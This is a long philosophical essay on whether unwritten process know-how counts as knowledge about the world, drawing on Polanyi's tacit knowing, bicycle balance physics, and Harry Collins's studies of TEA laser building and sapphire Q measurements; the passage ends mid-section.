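# Tacit Knowledge in Expert Practice: Whether Unwritten Process Know-How Is Knowledge About the World

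## What process know-how is and what it would take to count as knowledge

Process know-how is the ability to make a physical process give the wanted result. It includes the settings of a furnace, the order of the steps, the judgement that a melt is ready, and the fixes people apply when something goes wrong. Much of it is unwritten. Philosophers and sociologists usually discuss it as tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. Delaney (1998), in *Knowledge, tacit*, defines tacit knowledge as a form of implicit knowledge that we rely on for both learning and acting. Writers disagree about whether what a furnace hand or a glassblower has is knowledge and, if it is, what it is knowledge of.

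In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi describes a machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs that failed to work after it was imported into Hungary, although an identical machine was working in Germany. He concluded that "indefinable knowledge" is still an essential part of technology, even in modern industries. Polanyi knew the lamp industry first-hand. *Egyesült Izzó* (Gábor, 2008), a history of the Budapest lamp works, includes him in its history of the incandescent lamp, and *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) lists the krypton lamp among the industrial patents to which he contributed.

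The story alone does not prove that. If the two machines were alike, the difference lay in something that did not come with the machine. It might have been the operators' skill, but it might also have been the glass, the gas, or a setting the makers left out of the papers. Even if the German operators were doing something the Hungarian operators were not, there are several possible reasons it did not reach Hungary, and discussions of tacit knowledge often fail to distinguish them.

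### Undocumented, unstated and unstatable

The simplest possibility is that nobody had written it down. The operators in Germany might have turned the burners down on damp days, and told every new hand to do the same, while the manual had no line about it. Such gaps are common. *Designing a Co-creation System for the Development of Work-process-related Learning Material* describes a plant of an international health care company where operation managers compared the documented work sequences with what workers on the floor were doing and found that many did not match. The managers also noticed that the plant had adequate written instructions for solving problem cases, but in a form that other employees could not use. If explicit knowledge is knowledge set out so that others can use it, writing something down is not enough to make it explicit. The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) makes the same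 point in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* by asking whether anyone could have told the contents of the Rosetta Stone before scholars translated it.

A person may also know something without ever having stated it, perhaps because no one asked, it seemed too obvious to mention, or keeping quiet was profitable. Whether someone has stated what they know is a separate question from whether it has been documented. A foreman who warns each apprentice about damp days has stated what he knows, even if no one has written it down. Conversely, a recorder on a plant's air line may log every pressure an operator uses, even if she has never mentioned pressure to anyone. For some unwritten know-how, no one is left who could state it. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* distinguishes tacit knowledge from knowledge that people have lost, failed to understand or suppressed. All of these can look the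 same to someone who finds only a gap in the records.

Some know-how cannot be stated. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, a paper written for physicists, gives the example of riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and they can ride perfectly well even if their idea of how they do it is entirely wrong.

"Cannot be stated" is ambiguous, though, because it doesn't specify who cannot do the stating. Malik (2021), in the philosophical article *Tacit Knowing*, adopts a distinction from the education researcher Georg Hans Neuweg. On the weak concept of tacit knowing, a cyclist cannot put the skill into words, but a physicist could analyse the ride and write out the physical rules that the cyclist unknowingly follows. On the strong concept, nobody can put the skill into words, because the knowing cannot be translated into propositions. Malik attributes the strong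 concept to Polanyi. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a paper on how facts travel between people, finds him less consistent. Polanyi describes skilled performance as the observance of rules that the performer does not know "as such", but somebody else might be able to write those rules down. Elsewhere he says that important technical processes can "rarely be completely specified", and then only after extensive scientific research. The LSE paper concludes that he wanted to keep both readings, because the strong one was more impressive and the weak one was safer to fall back on.

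The same ambiguity has caused a dispute in management studies. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi treated tacit knowledge as knowledge that can be made explicit but has not been yet. Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, says this misreads Polanyi by ignoring the "essential ineffability" of tacit knowledge. Collins traces much of the confusion to the word "tacit", which in the dictionary describes what people have not expressed but in Polanyi's usage describes what they cannot express.

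The distinction would have mattered in practice to a factory manager in Hungary. If the manual lacked a line, the manager could have written to Germany for it. If the German operators had a habit they had never mentioned, someone would have had to ask the right question. If they could not say what they were doing, an engineer might still have found out by measuring it. If nobody could explain it, the manager's only remaining option would have been to send people to work beside the Germans until they picked it up.

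### The ordinary conditions for knowing a fact

It is hard to decide whether process know-how counts as knowledge, partly because philosophers worked out the usual conditions for knowledge with facts in mind. On an account that goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, an operator knows that a furnace is at 700 °C if the operator believes it, it is true, and the operator has a justification for believing it. Malik adds a fourth condition that some philosophers impose, a secure method of arriving at the belief.

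The extra condition is meant to solve a problem that the American philosopher Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. He described cases in which a person has a justified true belief and yet does not seem to know. For example, a furnace operator reads 700 on a gauge that has been reliable for years but jammed at 700 last night. By coincidence, the furnace is at 700 now. The operator has a good reason for a true belief, but most people would hesitate to say that the operator knows the temperature, since an hour later the same reading would have been wrong. Philosophers have not agreed on how to word the missing condition, but roughly, the belief must not be true by mere luck.

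Know-how fits this scheme badly. An experienced glassblower may have no belief about how hard to blow, or may hold a false one, like Polanyi's cyclist, and still turn out sound bulbs. The truth condition is also hard to apply, because a way of blowing can work or fail but can't be true or false. And the glassblower may have no justification to offer except that the bulbs come out right. The condition that rules out luck carries over best, because one sound bulb could be a fluke, but ten thousand, made on different days and from different batches of glass, could hardly be. Even so, a long run of success may depend on a circumstance that nobody has noticed, such as the dry air of one workshop, and end when the work moves elsewhere.

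Malik thinks this poor fit counts against the conditions. On the classical definition, the cyclist may lack knowledge of how to ride while a physicist who has analysed the ride has it, even though everything the physicist found out depends on what this cyclist can do. Malik finds it implausible that the cyclist has no knowledge of any kind, and holds that having a competence is enough for knowing how. The argument is not conclusive, because a physiologist's knowledge of digestion similarly depends on what stomachs do, and we don't conclude that stomachs know how to digest.

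Noam Chomsky held that children have tacit knowledge of the universal principles of grammar. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose criticism Malik reports, answered that children have only a capacity to acquire knowledge of a language, and cautiously compared language learning to digestion. For Nagel, a person can know a rule without ever having formulated it, but it must in principle be possible to bring the rule to mind and have the person recognize it. There must also be some justification for the rule beyond the fact that people behave that way. Much process know-how would probably meet the recognition condition. An operator who sees a film of herself easing off the pressure may well agree that this is what she does, though she may not recognize the timing of her wrist muscles. Malik objects that Nagel's conditions would also exclude what Bertrand Russell called knowledge by acquaintance,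 which does not consist of true or false beliefs and which philosophers usually accept as knowledge. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the conditions for knowing facts cover all knowledge, but it leaves open whether they also wrongly exclude the glassblower's skill.

### What "about the world" means

Nagel's complaint about grammar also bears on what know-how is about. We have to consult English speakers to find out whether a sentence is good English, and a wrong sentence could become right if they all changed their habits. Whether a lamp bulb leaks does not depend on what lamp makers agree on. Know-how is about the world if its success depends on something that practitioners cannot change by agreement.

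We can test whether a practice rests on facts about the world or only on convention by asking whether the product would still come out right if everyone in the trade agreed to do it differently. If all glassmakers agreed to stop annealing, the slow cooling that relieves strain in glass, much of their ware would still crack. If bulb makers agreed to put a left-handed thread on every bulb, the bulbs would light as well as before, provided that socket makers changed their threads to match.

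The test works only if the standard for "right" stays fixed. A trade agrees on how large a bubble it will tolerate in a bulb, so a new standard could make rejected bulbs acceptable without any change in the glass. Polanyi went further and made human purposes part of the idea of a technology. According to Beira, he held that all technology is equivalent to a "conditional command", because nobody can define a technique without acknowledging the advantages it might serve. An invention must also be economic. A process that is profitable at one price of gas may be worthless at another, whereas supply and demand have no bearing on the validity of pure science. Polanyi therefore distinguished what he called an operational principle, the rule for making and using a device, from any statement of natural fact, and he pointed to patent law, which protects inventions but not discoveries.

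On this view a recipe does not describe nature, but its success still depends on nature. In a Yale lecture of the early 1960s, Polanyi said that trying out a machine tests its "practical feasibility" and does not verify any natural law. The lamp machine in Hungary lacked that feasibility, and no agreement among the people around it could have made it produce a sound bulb.

If a process is changed and the product still comes out sound, that does not always show that the old way was arbitrary. Two cooling schedules may both give sound glass, and a trade may have settled on one of them out of habit. The choice between them is then a convention, but the properties of glass still limit which schedules will work.

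Judges of quality are a harder case than makers, because often the only sign that a judgement is right is that other judges share it. The LSE paper remarks that connoisseurship, the trained eye or palate of the expert, passes quite quickly into delusion and charlatanry. It reads Polanyi as holding that every discernible difference in quality has a physical explanation, even if no instrument can yet detect it. If so, one can check a cloth grader's judgement without asking a second grader, for instance by seeing which bolts wear out first. Where no such check is possible even in principle, the judgement fails the test, because nothing would have gone wrong if the graders had all agreed on a different ranking.

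Something can pass the test without being knowledge. Collins asks whether a sieve has the knowledge to sort big items from small. A sieve sorts correctly regardless of what people agree on, yet few people would say it knows anything. A case for the glassblower's knowledge therefore has to show both that the glass, rather than people's agreement, determines whether the skill works, and that the skill is knowledge the glassblower has. An argument for one of these claims may not support the other.

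### The rival answers

Some philosophers, called intellectualists, hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their view, a glassblower who knows how to blow a bulb knows that a particular way of blowing is a way to make one, even if the glassblower cannot describe it. A point made by the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor, whom the LSE paper discusses, supports this view. Fodor wrote that a creature can know how to do something without knowing the answer to the question of how it is done, but only if there is an answer. That answer is a fact the practitioner could know, but intellectualists still have to show that the practitioner knows it and does not merely act in accordance with it. The weak concept of tacit knowing suits intellectualism because it allows that an observer can put the whole skill into propositions.

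Anti-intellectualists reply that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge. The position takes its terms from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which separates knowing how from knowing that, and many who hold it identify knowing how with an ability. Polanyi is an anti-intellectualist, and Malik classes him as a "radical" one. On this view, the glassblower's lack of true beliefs about blowing is not a defect, because the knowledge does not consist of beliefs. But since sieves and stomachs also have abilities, anti-intellectualists have to explain what makes an ability knowledge.

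One can also admire a skill but deny that it is knowledge. Nagel did this with innate grammar, and a critic could extend his view to the parts of a craft that the craftsman could never recognise or assess. Neuweg comes close to this position on different grounds. He calls competence "categorically different" from knowledge, which he describes as a freezing of practice, yet he is willing to speak of competent people as "knowing". Part of the disagreement may be over words, but there is also a substantive question about whether the practitioner's success involves any grasp of why or when the method works, or only a trained response that happens to suit the conditions.

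The remaining answer is that experts share a convention, a way of doing things that each follows because the others do. Nyiri, in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, argues that understanding practical knowledge requires an analysis of tradition, and Polanyi thought that a society must submit to tradition to preserve its skills. But people can inherit a method through tradition that works for reasons unrelated to tradition. Apprentices may learn annealing only by copying a master, but the glass would still crack without it. To show that know-how is convention, one has to show that its content, and not just the way people learn it, depends on the group.

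A single recipe can contain all of these. A sheet of instructions for blowing a glass bulb by hand might give a temperature for the glass, a fact that anyone with a good gauge can check. It might tell the worker to start when the glass sags "like honey", which takes practice to recognise, and to keep the pipe turning evenly, which takes manual skill. It might put the maker's mark on the left of the neck, though the right would do as well. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, argues that no such sheet could be complete, because carrying out a technique always involves judgement, dexterity and experience. The sheet might also tell the worker to tap the pipe twice before blowing. The tap might settle the glass, or it might be a habit the workers picked up from whoever taught them, and they may be unable to say which.

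## Polanyi's account of tacit knowing

Polanyi thought it normal for skilled people to be unable to explain parts of what they do. A glassworker, for example, may tap the pipe twice before blowing but be unable to say whether the tap matters. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi explained this by the way people divide their attention when they use a tool, recognise a face or ride a bicycle. He then concluded, much more broadly, that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge and that tacit knowing puts people in contact with reality.

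### Attending from one thing to another

In his 1962 paper, Polanyi described a person groping along a dark corridor with a stick. At first, the person feels the stick jerk against their palm. With practice, they feel its tip hitting a wall or a step. The stick still knocks against their hand, but they now rely on the knocks to attend to something further away.

Polanyi called the awareness of the knocks subsidiary and the awareness of the wall focal. We are subsidiarily aware of what we rely on while attending to something else, and focally aware of what we attend to. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) describes this as attending "from" one thing "to" another. Tacit knowing is the act of joining the two, which he called integration.

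Hammering a nail works the same way. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi says that we attend to both the hammer and the nail, but we watch the nail and only feel the handle. The feeling in the palm helps us aim the next stroke. A glassblower presumably does something similar, watching the bulb swell while relying on the weight of the pipe and the pressure in the cheeks.

When we recognise an acquaintance's face, we rely on its features while attending to the whole, and we can hardly say which features we relied on. Polanyi mentions in his 1962 paper that the British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that even this likeness gave the police only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised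 him only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. Polanyi thought that doctors recognise diseases and taxonomists recognise insects in much the same way, and that they learn to do so by practising under a teacher.

Polanyi's account is supposed to explain why experts cannot tell us what they rely on. They know the particulars only by attending to the whole, which they lose if they focus on the particulars instead. A pianist who starts watching his fingers gets confused and may have to stop. If you say the word "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, it stops meaning anything. Polanyi concluded that we cannot have subsidiary and focal awareness of the same thing at once.

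That conclusion combines a point of logic with a claim about psychology. If attending to a thing exclusively in itself means not relying on it for anything else, the two kinds of awareness exclude each other by definition. But whether watching one's fingers ruins one's playing is an empirical question, and the answer varies. Polanyi conceded in 1966 that the loss of meaning is "hardly ever complete", and in 1962 that motion studies, which break a skill into separate movements, can help in training. A pianist who cannot watch his fingers during a performance can watch a film of them afterwards. The division of attention therefore better explains why people cannot report on a skill while using it than why nobody could ever describe it.

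Subsidiary awareness need not be unconscious. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but cannot state the principles by which he keeps his balance. At the other extreme, the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and his collaborators found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. In another experiment, Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked.

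Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University, used the shock experiment to answer a suspicion that his idea contradicts itself. It seems odd for anyone to point to something that he knows and cannot tell. In the experiment, the subject has the knowledge and the experimenter points to it. This answer works only because the experimenter could have read out the list of syllables that the subjects knew but could not tell.

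### The bicycle

The bicycle was Polanyi's favourite example, and he gave a formula for keeping one upright. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side has to steer into a curve on that side. The radius *r* of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* is the angle of imbalance.

The missing constant comes from elementary mechanics. From the rider's point of view, gravity pulls the leaning bicycle further over while the turn pushes it back up. These effects balance when *v*²/*r* = *g* tan *α*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For small angles, tan *α* is nearly equal to *α* in radians, which gives Polanyi's rule. A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 3 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 10.5 metres. At 6 metres per second, the same lean needs a radius of about 42 metres, four times as large.

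Polanyi said that this knowledge, though true, does not help a learner who does not already know it tacitly. One reason is that a rider would fall before they could estimate their speed and angle of lean, square the speed, divide by the angle and steer accordingly. Another is that the formula gives a radius in metres, whereas the learner has to know how far to turn the handlebars and what 5 degrees of lean feels like. A longer manual could relate the radius to the angle of the handlebars, but the learner would still have to connect that angle with a feeling in the arms.

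His lecture has a cleaner example, with a very simple rule. People who put on spectacles that swap left and right know they must treat everything on the right as being on the left and vice versa, but they are still helpless. George Stratton, who first studied inverted vision in 1896, could find his way about after wearing such spectacles for eight days. In a later experiment by Snyder and Pronko, someone asked a practised wearer looking out from a tall building whether things seemed upside down. He wished they had not asked, because he had not thought about it until then. Polanyi explained the initial helplessness by saying that applying the rule takes too long. If so, the rule may fully describe what the wearer has to do without helping them do it.

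The physics of bicycles is more complicated than the formula, partly because the balance the formula describes is unstable. A cyclist who keeps to a curve of exactly 10.5 metres radius at 3 metres per second will stay at 5 degrees only until something disturbs the lean. The bicycle will then tip further in or swing upright and over to the other side. To stay up, the rider has to keep changing the curve as the lean changes, which agrees with the remark in *Personal Knowledge* that cyclists continuously counteract their accidental imbalance.

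The formula also becomes impractical at low speeds. At 1 metre per second, a lean of 5 degrees would require a turning radius of about 1.2 metres, little more than the distance between the wheels. The Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding* explains that the centrifugal force is too weak at very low speed and is replaced by another force, which depends on how quickly the rider turns the handlebars.

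The bicycle also does some of the steering itself. The New Statesman (2013) describes how a riderless bicycle, rolling fast enough, wobbles and recovers when pushed from the side. Physicists traditionally attributed much of this stability to the gyroscopic effect, a spinning wheel's resistance to tilting. Hugh Hunt, an engineer at Cambridge, says this effect cannot keep an everyday cyclist upright because the wheels are too light and turn too slowly. Physics Today's *The stability of the bicycle* recounts experiments by David Jones, who tried to build an unrideable bicycle by cancelling the forces thought to stabilise it. BikeRadar's *Your bike's secret to staying upright is actually a mystery* reports more recent work by Kooijman and colleagues, who concluded that the old claims about which features a self-stable bicycle must have were not quite true. They encouraged designers to try front-fork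 arrangements that had previously been ruled out.

This affects what we can say the cyclist knows, though it doesn't refute Polanyi's formula for a steady turn. In recordings of blindfolded riders on a bicycle without gyroscopic or castor stability, handlebar movements mainly followed, after a short delay, how fast the bicycle was tipping, whereas Polanyi's formula refers to how far it has tipped. So it seems wrong to say that cyclists tacitly follow his rule, although their riding roughly conforms to it. On an ordinary bicycle, the frame also helps keep the cyclist upright, and this is not part of anyone's know-how. The same could be true of a furnace or a bulb-blowing machine that happens to correct its operator's small mistakes.

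### Why explicit knowledge is supposed to rest on tacit knowledge

If a rule for cycling is useless to someone who lacks the skill to apply it, the same might be true of all rules. Polanyi thought so, and declared that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A statement, formula or map gives a person knowledge of something only if the person understands it and can apply it.
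2. Understanding and applying it takes skill.
3. Further rules cannot replace this skill, because the person would have to understand and apply those rules too.
4. A skill that does not consist in following stated rules is tacit knowledge.
5. Therefore all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge.

The first premise is plausible as long as it concerns knowing and not truth. Polanyi says in *Personal Knowledge* that a map is right or wrong in itself. A furnace manual can likewise be correct while locked in a cupboard, but nobody knows anything from it until someone reads it and sees which dial it refers to.

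Polanyi supports the second premise with the example of someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. This person must match the illustrations to the parts, then try out the operations, and will be able to drive only when the text has sunk to the back of the mind. In *Tacit Knowledge/Knowing and the Problem of Articulation*, Yu finds two tacit processes in Polanyi's account of language, giving symbols a meaning and understanding them. The premise seems true, but the skill it requires may be very ordinary. To follow the instruction "hold at 700 °C for an hour", a worker must be able to read, use a clock and watch a gauge.

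The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress to argue that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that. Polanyi also made the point in terms of mathematics. Even if a set of formulas answered every question about experience, somebody would still have to relate the formulas to experience, and a theory that claimed to include its own application would be like a tool whose description included its user. This is convincing, but it shows only that every set of instructions leaves something unstated. It doesn't follow that there is some particular thing that no instructions could state, since one set may state what another leaves out.

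The fourth premise is less clearly true, because a skill might be an ability without being knowledge. Yu points out that Polanyi often writes "tacit powers" where we would expect "tacit knowledge", and that he traced these powers back through rats learning a maze to single-celled organisms. A critic could accept that all explicit knowledge rests on these powers and still deny that they are knowledge, as Nagel did with the child's capacity for grammar. Polanyi answered by identifying tacit knowing with understanding, in a sense broad enough to include success in a skill. That makes the conclusion follow, but someone who doubts that the glassblower's skill is knowledge will also doubt that it is understanding in the ordinary sense.

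The first three premises alone support only the more modest conclusion that using explicit knowledge always takes some ability that the user has not reduced to rules. This is true of even the simplest instruction sheet, and workers in both Germany and Hungary could presumably read a manual, so it cannot explain why the lamp machine worked in Germany and failed in Hungary. To show that the Germans had special tacit knowledge, we would need evidence about the two factories.

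### Contact with reality

Polanyi thought tacit knowing involved more than a feeling of competence. He defined the real as whatever may yet show itself in an inexhaustible range of unexpected ways. When we integrate clues to recognize a face, diagnose a disease or form a scientific theory, we believe we have found something that already existed and will have further consequences we cannot yet foresee.

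Polanyi's main example in *Personal Knowledge* is Copernicus, who preferred to view the planets from the sun although the senses show the sun rising every morning. The new system appealed at first because it was intellectually satisfying. But Polanyi says that those who accepted it early were committing themselves to an indefinite range of future confirmations. Copernicus could not have known that Kepler would replace his circles with ellipses, or that Newton would explain the ellipses by gravitation. Polanyi takes later discoveries like these as the sign that a theory has made contact with something real.

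*The Tacit Dimension* extends this to discoveries not yet made. A scientist who picks out a good problem has, in Polanyi's phrase, a "tacit foreknowledge of yet undiscovered things". Polanyi supported the idea with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates questions an untaught slave until he solves a geometry problem. Malik thinks the example is badly chosen, because the slave gives no hint of the answer until Socrates draws it out, whereas tacit knowing is always evident in a hunch or a competent performance.

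According to Polanyi, commitment keeps such hunches from being merely private. The Gifford Archives' summary of *Personal Knowledge* describes personal knowledge as an intellectual commitment that takes the form of a responsible decision. The person makes this commitment with what Polanyi calls universal intent, meaning that he holds the finding to be true for everyone and not just for himself. An experienced foundry worker who says that the metal is ready to pour thinks that anyone who disagrees is mistaken about the metal, rather than expressing a different preference.

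But people who are wrong can be just as committed, and can intend their claims just as universally. Some of Polanyi's own examples show this. In the room designed by the psychologist Adelbert Ames, which looks rectangular but is skewed, a small boy in one corner appears taller than a grown man in another, even to people who know about the trick. Polanyi also cites the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who found that the Azande of central Africa could turn any argument against their poison oracle into support for it. Polanyi used this case to show that a way of speaking can mislead everyone who speaks that way, but it also shows sincere commitment to something false. Physicists were similarly firm in 1925, when D. C. Miller announced experimental evidence against relativity and his colleagues set it aside in the hope that it would turn out to be wrong. They were right about relativity,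 but they could not have known this from their confidence alone.

Polanyi accepted that tacit knowing can go wrong, and classed the Ames illusion as "mistaken tacit knowing". But he pointed out that perception is also fallible, yet has a considerable likelihood of being true, and that science could not begin without trusting it. If we trust perception, he argued, we cannot reasonably reject other tacit processes with a similar structure. Further clues can also correct these errors. If the observer taps the walls of the Ames room with a stick, the illusion eventually disappears and the room looks skewed. Cannon, in *Construing Polanyi's Tacit Knowing as Knowing by Acquaintance*, likewise defends trusting our powers of discovery until we have good reason to doubt them, arguing that people who try above all to avoid error will miss a good deal of truth.

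This is a reasonable defence of relying on trained judgement in general, but it doesn't show that any particular judgement is sound. Two processes can have the same structure and differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one grader has learned to see a flaw that weakens cloth, and another has learned to see an omen in the same flaw. Both may integrate clues they cannot name, and both may be certain. To find out whose judgement is reliable, we have to look at what happens to the cloth. Polanyi said in a footnote to the 1962 paper that the question of where the truthfulness of tacit integration comes from lay outside his scope.

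Polanyi's test of unforeseen consequences is more useful here than his appeal to commitment. If a glassblower's feel for one kind of glass also guides her correctly with a new shape or mixture, she has probably learned something about glass. But the test does not separate facts about nature from human arrangements. People invented the rules of chess, for example, and are still discovering their consequences. Polanyi would not have objected, since he counted minds as more real than stones because they can surprise us in more ways. His notion of reality therefore includes things that people can change by agreement, and knowledge that makes contact with reality so defined might still be knowledge of a convention.

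### What the knower cannot state and what nobody could state

Polanyi's examples support Neuweg's weak thesis, that the knower cannot state what he knows, much better than the strong thesis, that nobody could. The cyclist cannot state how he keeps his balance, but a physicist can, and Polanyi did so himself when he wrote down his formula. Even Hefferline's muscle twitches, which Polanyi called unspecifiable "in a stronger sense", were hidden only from the people who made them. The experimenters detected them by amplifying the muscle's electrical activity a million times.

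Not everyone shares Malik's view that Polanyi held the strong thesis. The Norwegian philosopher Harald Grimen, whose views Yu discusses, places Polanyi close to what Grimen calls the Gestalt thesis, that people cannot describe the background they rely on while relying on it, though they could describe it afterwards, or someone else could. Yu finds both theses in Polanyi and regards Polanyi's version of the strong one as more radical than Grimen's, because it makes knowledge that cannot be stated the foundation of everything else we know.

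There is evidence that Polanyi wanted more than the weak thesis. In 1962 he argued that motion studies are always incomplete, since a pupil who has learned every fragment of a skill must still find the knack of coordinating them. Analyzing an art can yield only what he called maxims, rules that are useful only to someone who already has some practical grasp of the art. And when a teacher succeeds in passing on a skill, the pupil has discovered by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him.

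These remarks show that words alone are often not enough to pass on a skill, but they don't show that words cannot describe it. A complete description of the forces, angles and timing in a bicycle ride might still not enable a reader to ride. Grimen's examples of the strong thesis, which include the qualities of sensations and the choreography of an action, similarly depend on the point that someone without first-hand experience could not acquire the knowledge from a description. If knowing how to ride means having the skill, then no description could contain it, and the strong thesis is true but unsurprising. If it means knowing how riding works, Polanyi gives no reason to think that a sufficiently patient observer could not write it down.

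## Why know-how goes unwritten: two laboratory cases

People with a working method often fail to pass on what others need to know, even if a patient observer could write down how the skill works. Harry Collins looked for the reasons among physicists trying to copy other physicists' results. In two of his cases, a laser and a ringing crystal, it was fairly easy to tell whether a copy had worked, so we can look for what the successful laboratories had that the others lacked.

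### Building a TEA laser

The lasers in the first case work by passing an electric discharge through a gas. At higher pressures, the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas unexcited. In the late 1960s, many laboratories wanted to raise the pressure to get more power, but nobody had announced success above about half an atmosphere. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. It used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent the discharge across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. This design is called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

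Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, he located seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers: two government laboratories, one of them a defence laboratory, and five university departments. He found them by the snowball method, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

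The laser equipment cost a modest £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. In two failed attempts, the builders had learned from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

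Contact didn't guarantee success either. Builders often failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone again. One group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work and they gave up. Their failure is much like Polanyi's story of the lamp machine in Hungary, except that we know some of the things that could go wrong with the laser.

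One was inductance, a circuit's opposition to changes in current. If a capacitor *C* discharges through an inductance *L* with little resistance, the first surge of current lasts about π√(*LC*). Quadrupling the inductance therefore doubles the duration of the surge, which gives an arc more time to form. At first, builders did not realise how much inductance mattered. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only his previous experience had let him see that another group's success depended on their transformer's inductance.

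In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave a simpler example, which the 1974 paper does not mention. People who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People with only a circuit diagram, which shows how parts connect but not how far apart to put them, naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the electrode was too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not work.

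Builders took the instructions for the electrodes too seriously. The laboratory that supplied the design of one model provided equations for the electrodes' shape, known as Rogowski profiles. It also gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very accurately, which one laboratory could not do. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The people who supplied the design knew how to make a laser work, but they were apparently wrong about what it needed. One developer said he had four theories of how such lasers worked that contradicted each other.

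These successes and failures did not depend on what physicists agreed on. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, and the long lead would have failed even if every physicist had agreed that it should work. The know-how was therefore about the world, even though some of the beliefs that came with it were false.

The evidence that contact was necessary is weaker. The snowball method finds people who know one another, so it could easily miss a laboratory that had built a laser from the literature without talking to anyone. Collins looked for such laboratories by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original articles. He found none. But of the seven laboratories he already knew about, the questionnaire found only three, the grant check four and the citation search one. If an isolated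 laboratory was as easy to find as those seven, and the methods worked independently, all three would have missed it about one time in five.

Secrecy also makes the result harder to interpret. Collins says the early articles were meant to claim priority and little else. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one said he told the truth but "not the whole truth". University laboratories feared that larger rivals would pick up their ideas and get ahead. If authors left things out on purpose, the failure of people who relied on their articles doesn't show that those things were hard to put into words.

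A later article was a better test, because it included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. One American laboratory set out to follow it but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before the outcome was known. He counts both visits and telephone calls as contact, but a caller can learn only what someone can say, so if builders got what they needed by telephone, someone could have written it down.

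*Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview about Collins's career, makes the study sound neater than it was. Collins recalls "a very clean result" in which everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one, and those with a dud had not, but the original paper reports several failures after visits. He also recalls adding the term "tacit knowledge" only after a referee suggested it. He had thought of laser builders as people learning a language or a way of life, and came to see the label as a mixed blessing because Polanyi was more concerned with personal understanding.

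### How long a sapphire rings

A good bell rings for a long time because it loses little energy in each vibration. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, or *Q*. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, calculate it as *Q* = π*fτ*, where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *τ* is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

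From about 1980, a group led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported *Q* values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists elsewhere were interested because they wanted to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time, by bouncing lasers off mirrors, and mirrors made of a high-*Q* material add less noise. But according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), nobody outside Moscow got above about 5×10⁷ until the summer of 1999, despite attempts at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow.

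The crystals vibrated at around 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, *τ* is about 53 minutes for the Moscow value and less than 7 minutes for the Western one. Collins says that ringing times can be on the order of decades, which must be a mistake for these crystals. A *τ* of minutes also fits his observation that about 20 minutes of ringing was enough for a good measurement.

To measure *Q*, the physicists hung a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, with the ends clamped above it, and pumped the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal ringing with an electric field, then switched off the field and watched the vibration die away with a laser. The trouble is that the crystal also loses energy to its support and to any remaining air. These losses add up:

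1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(support) + 1/*Q*(air)

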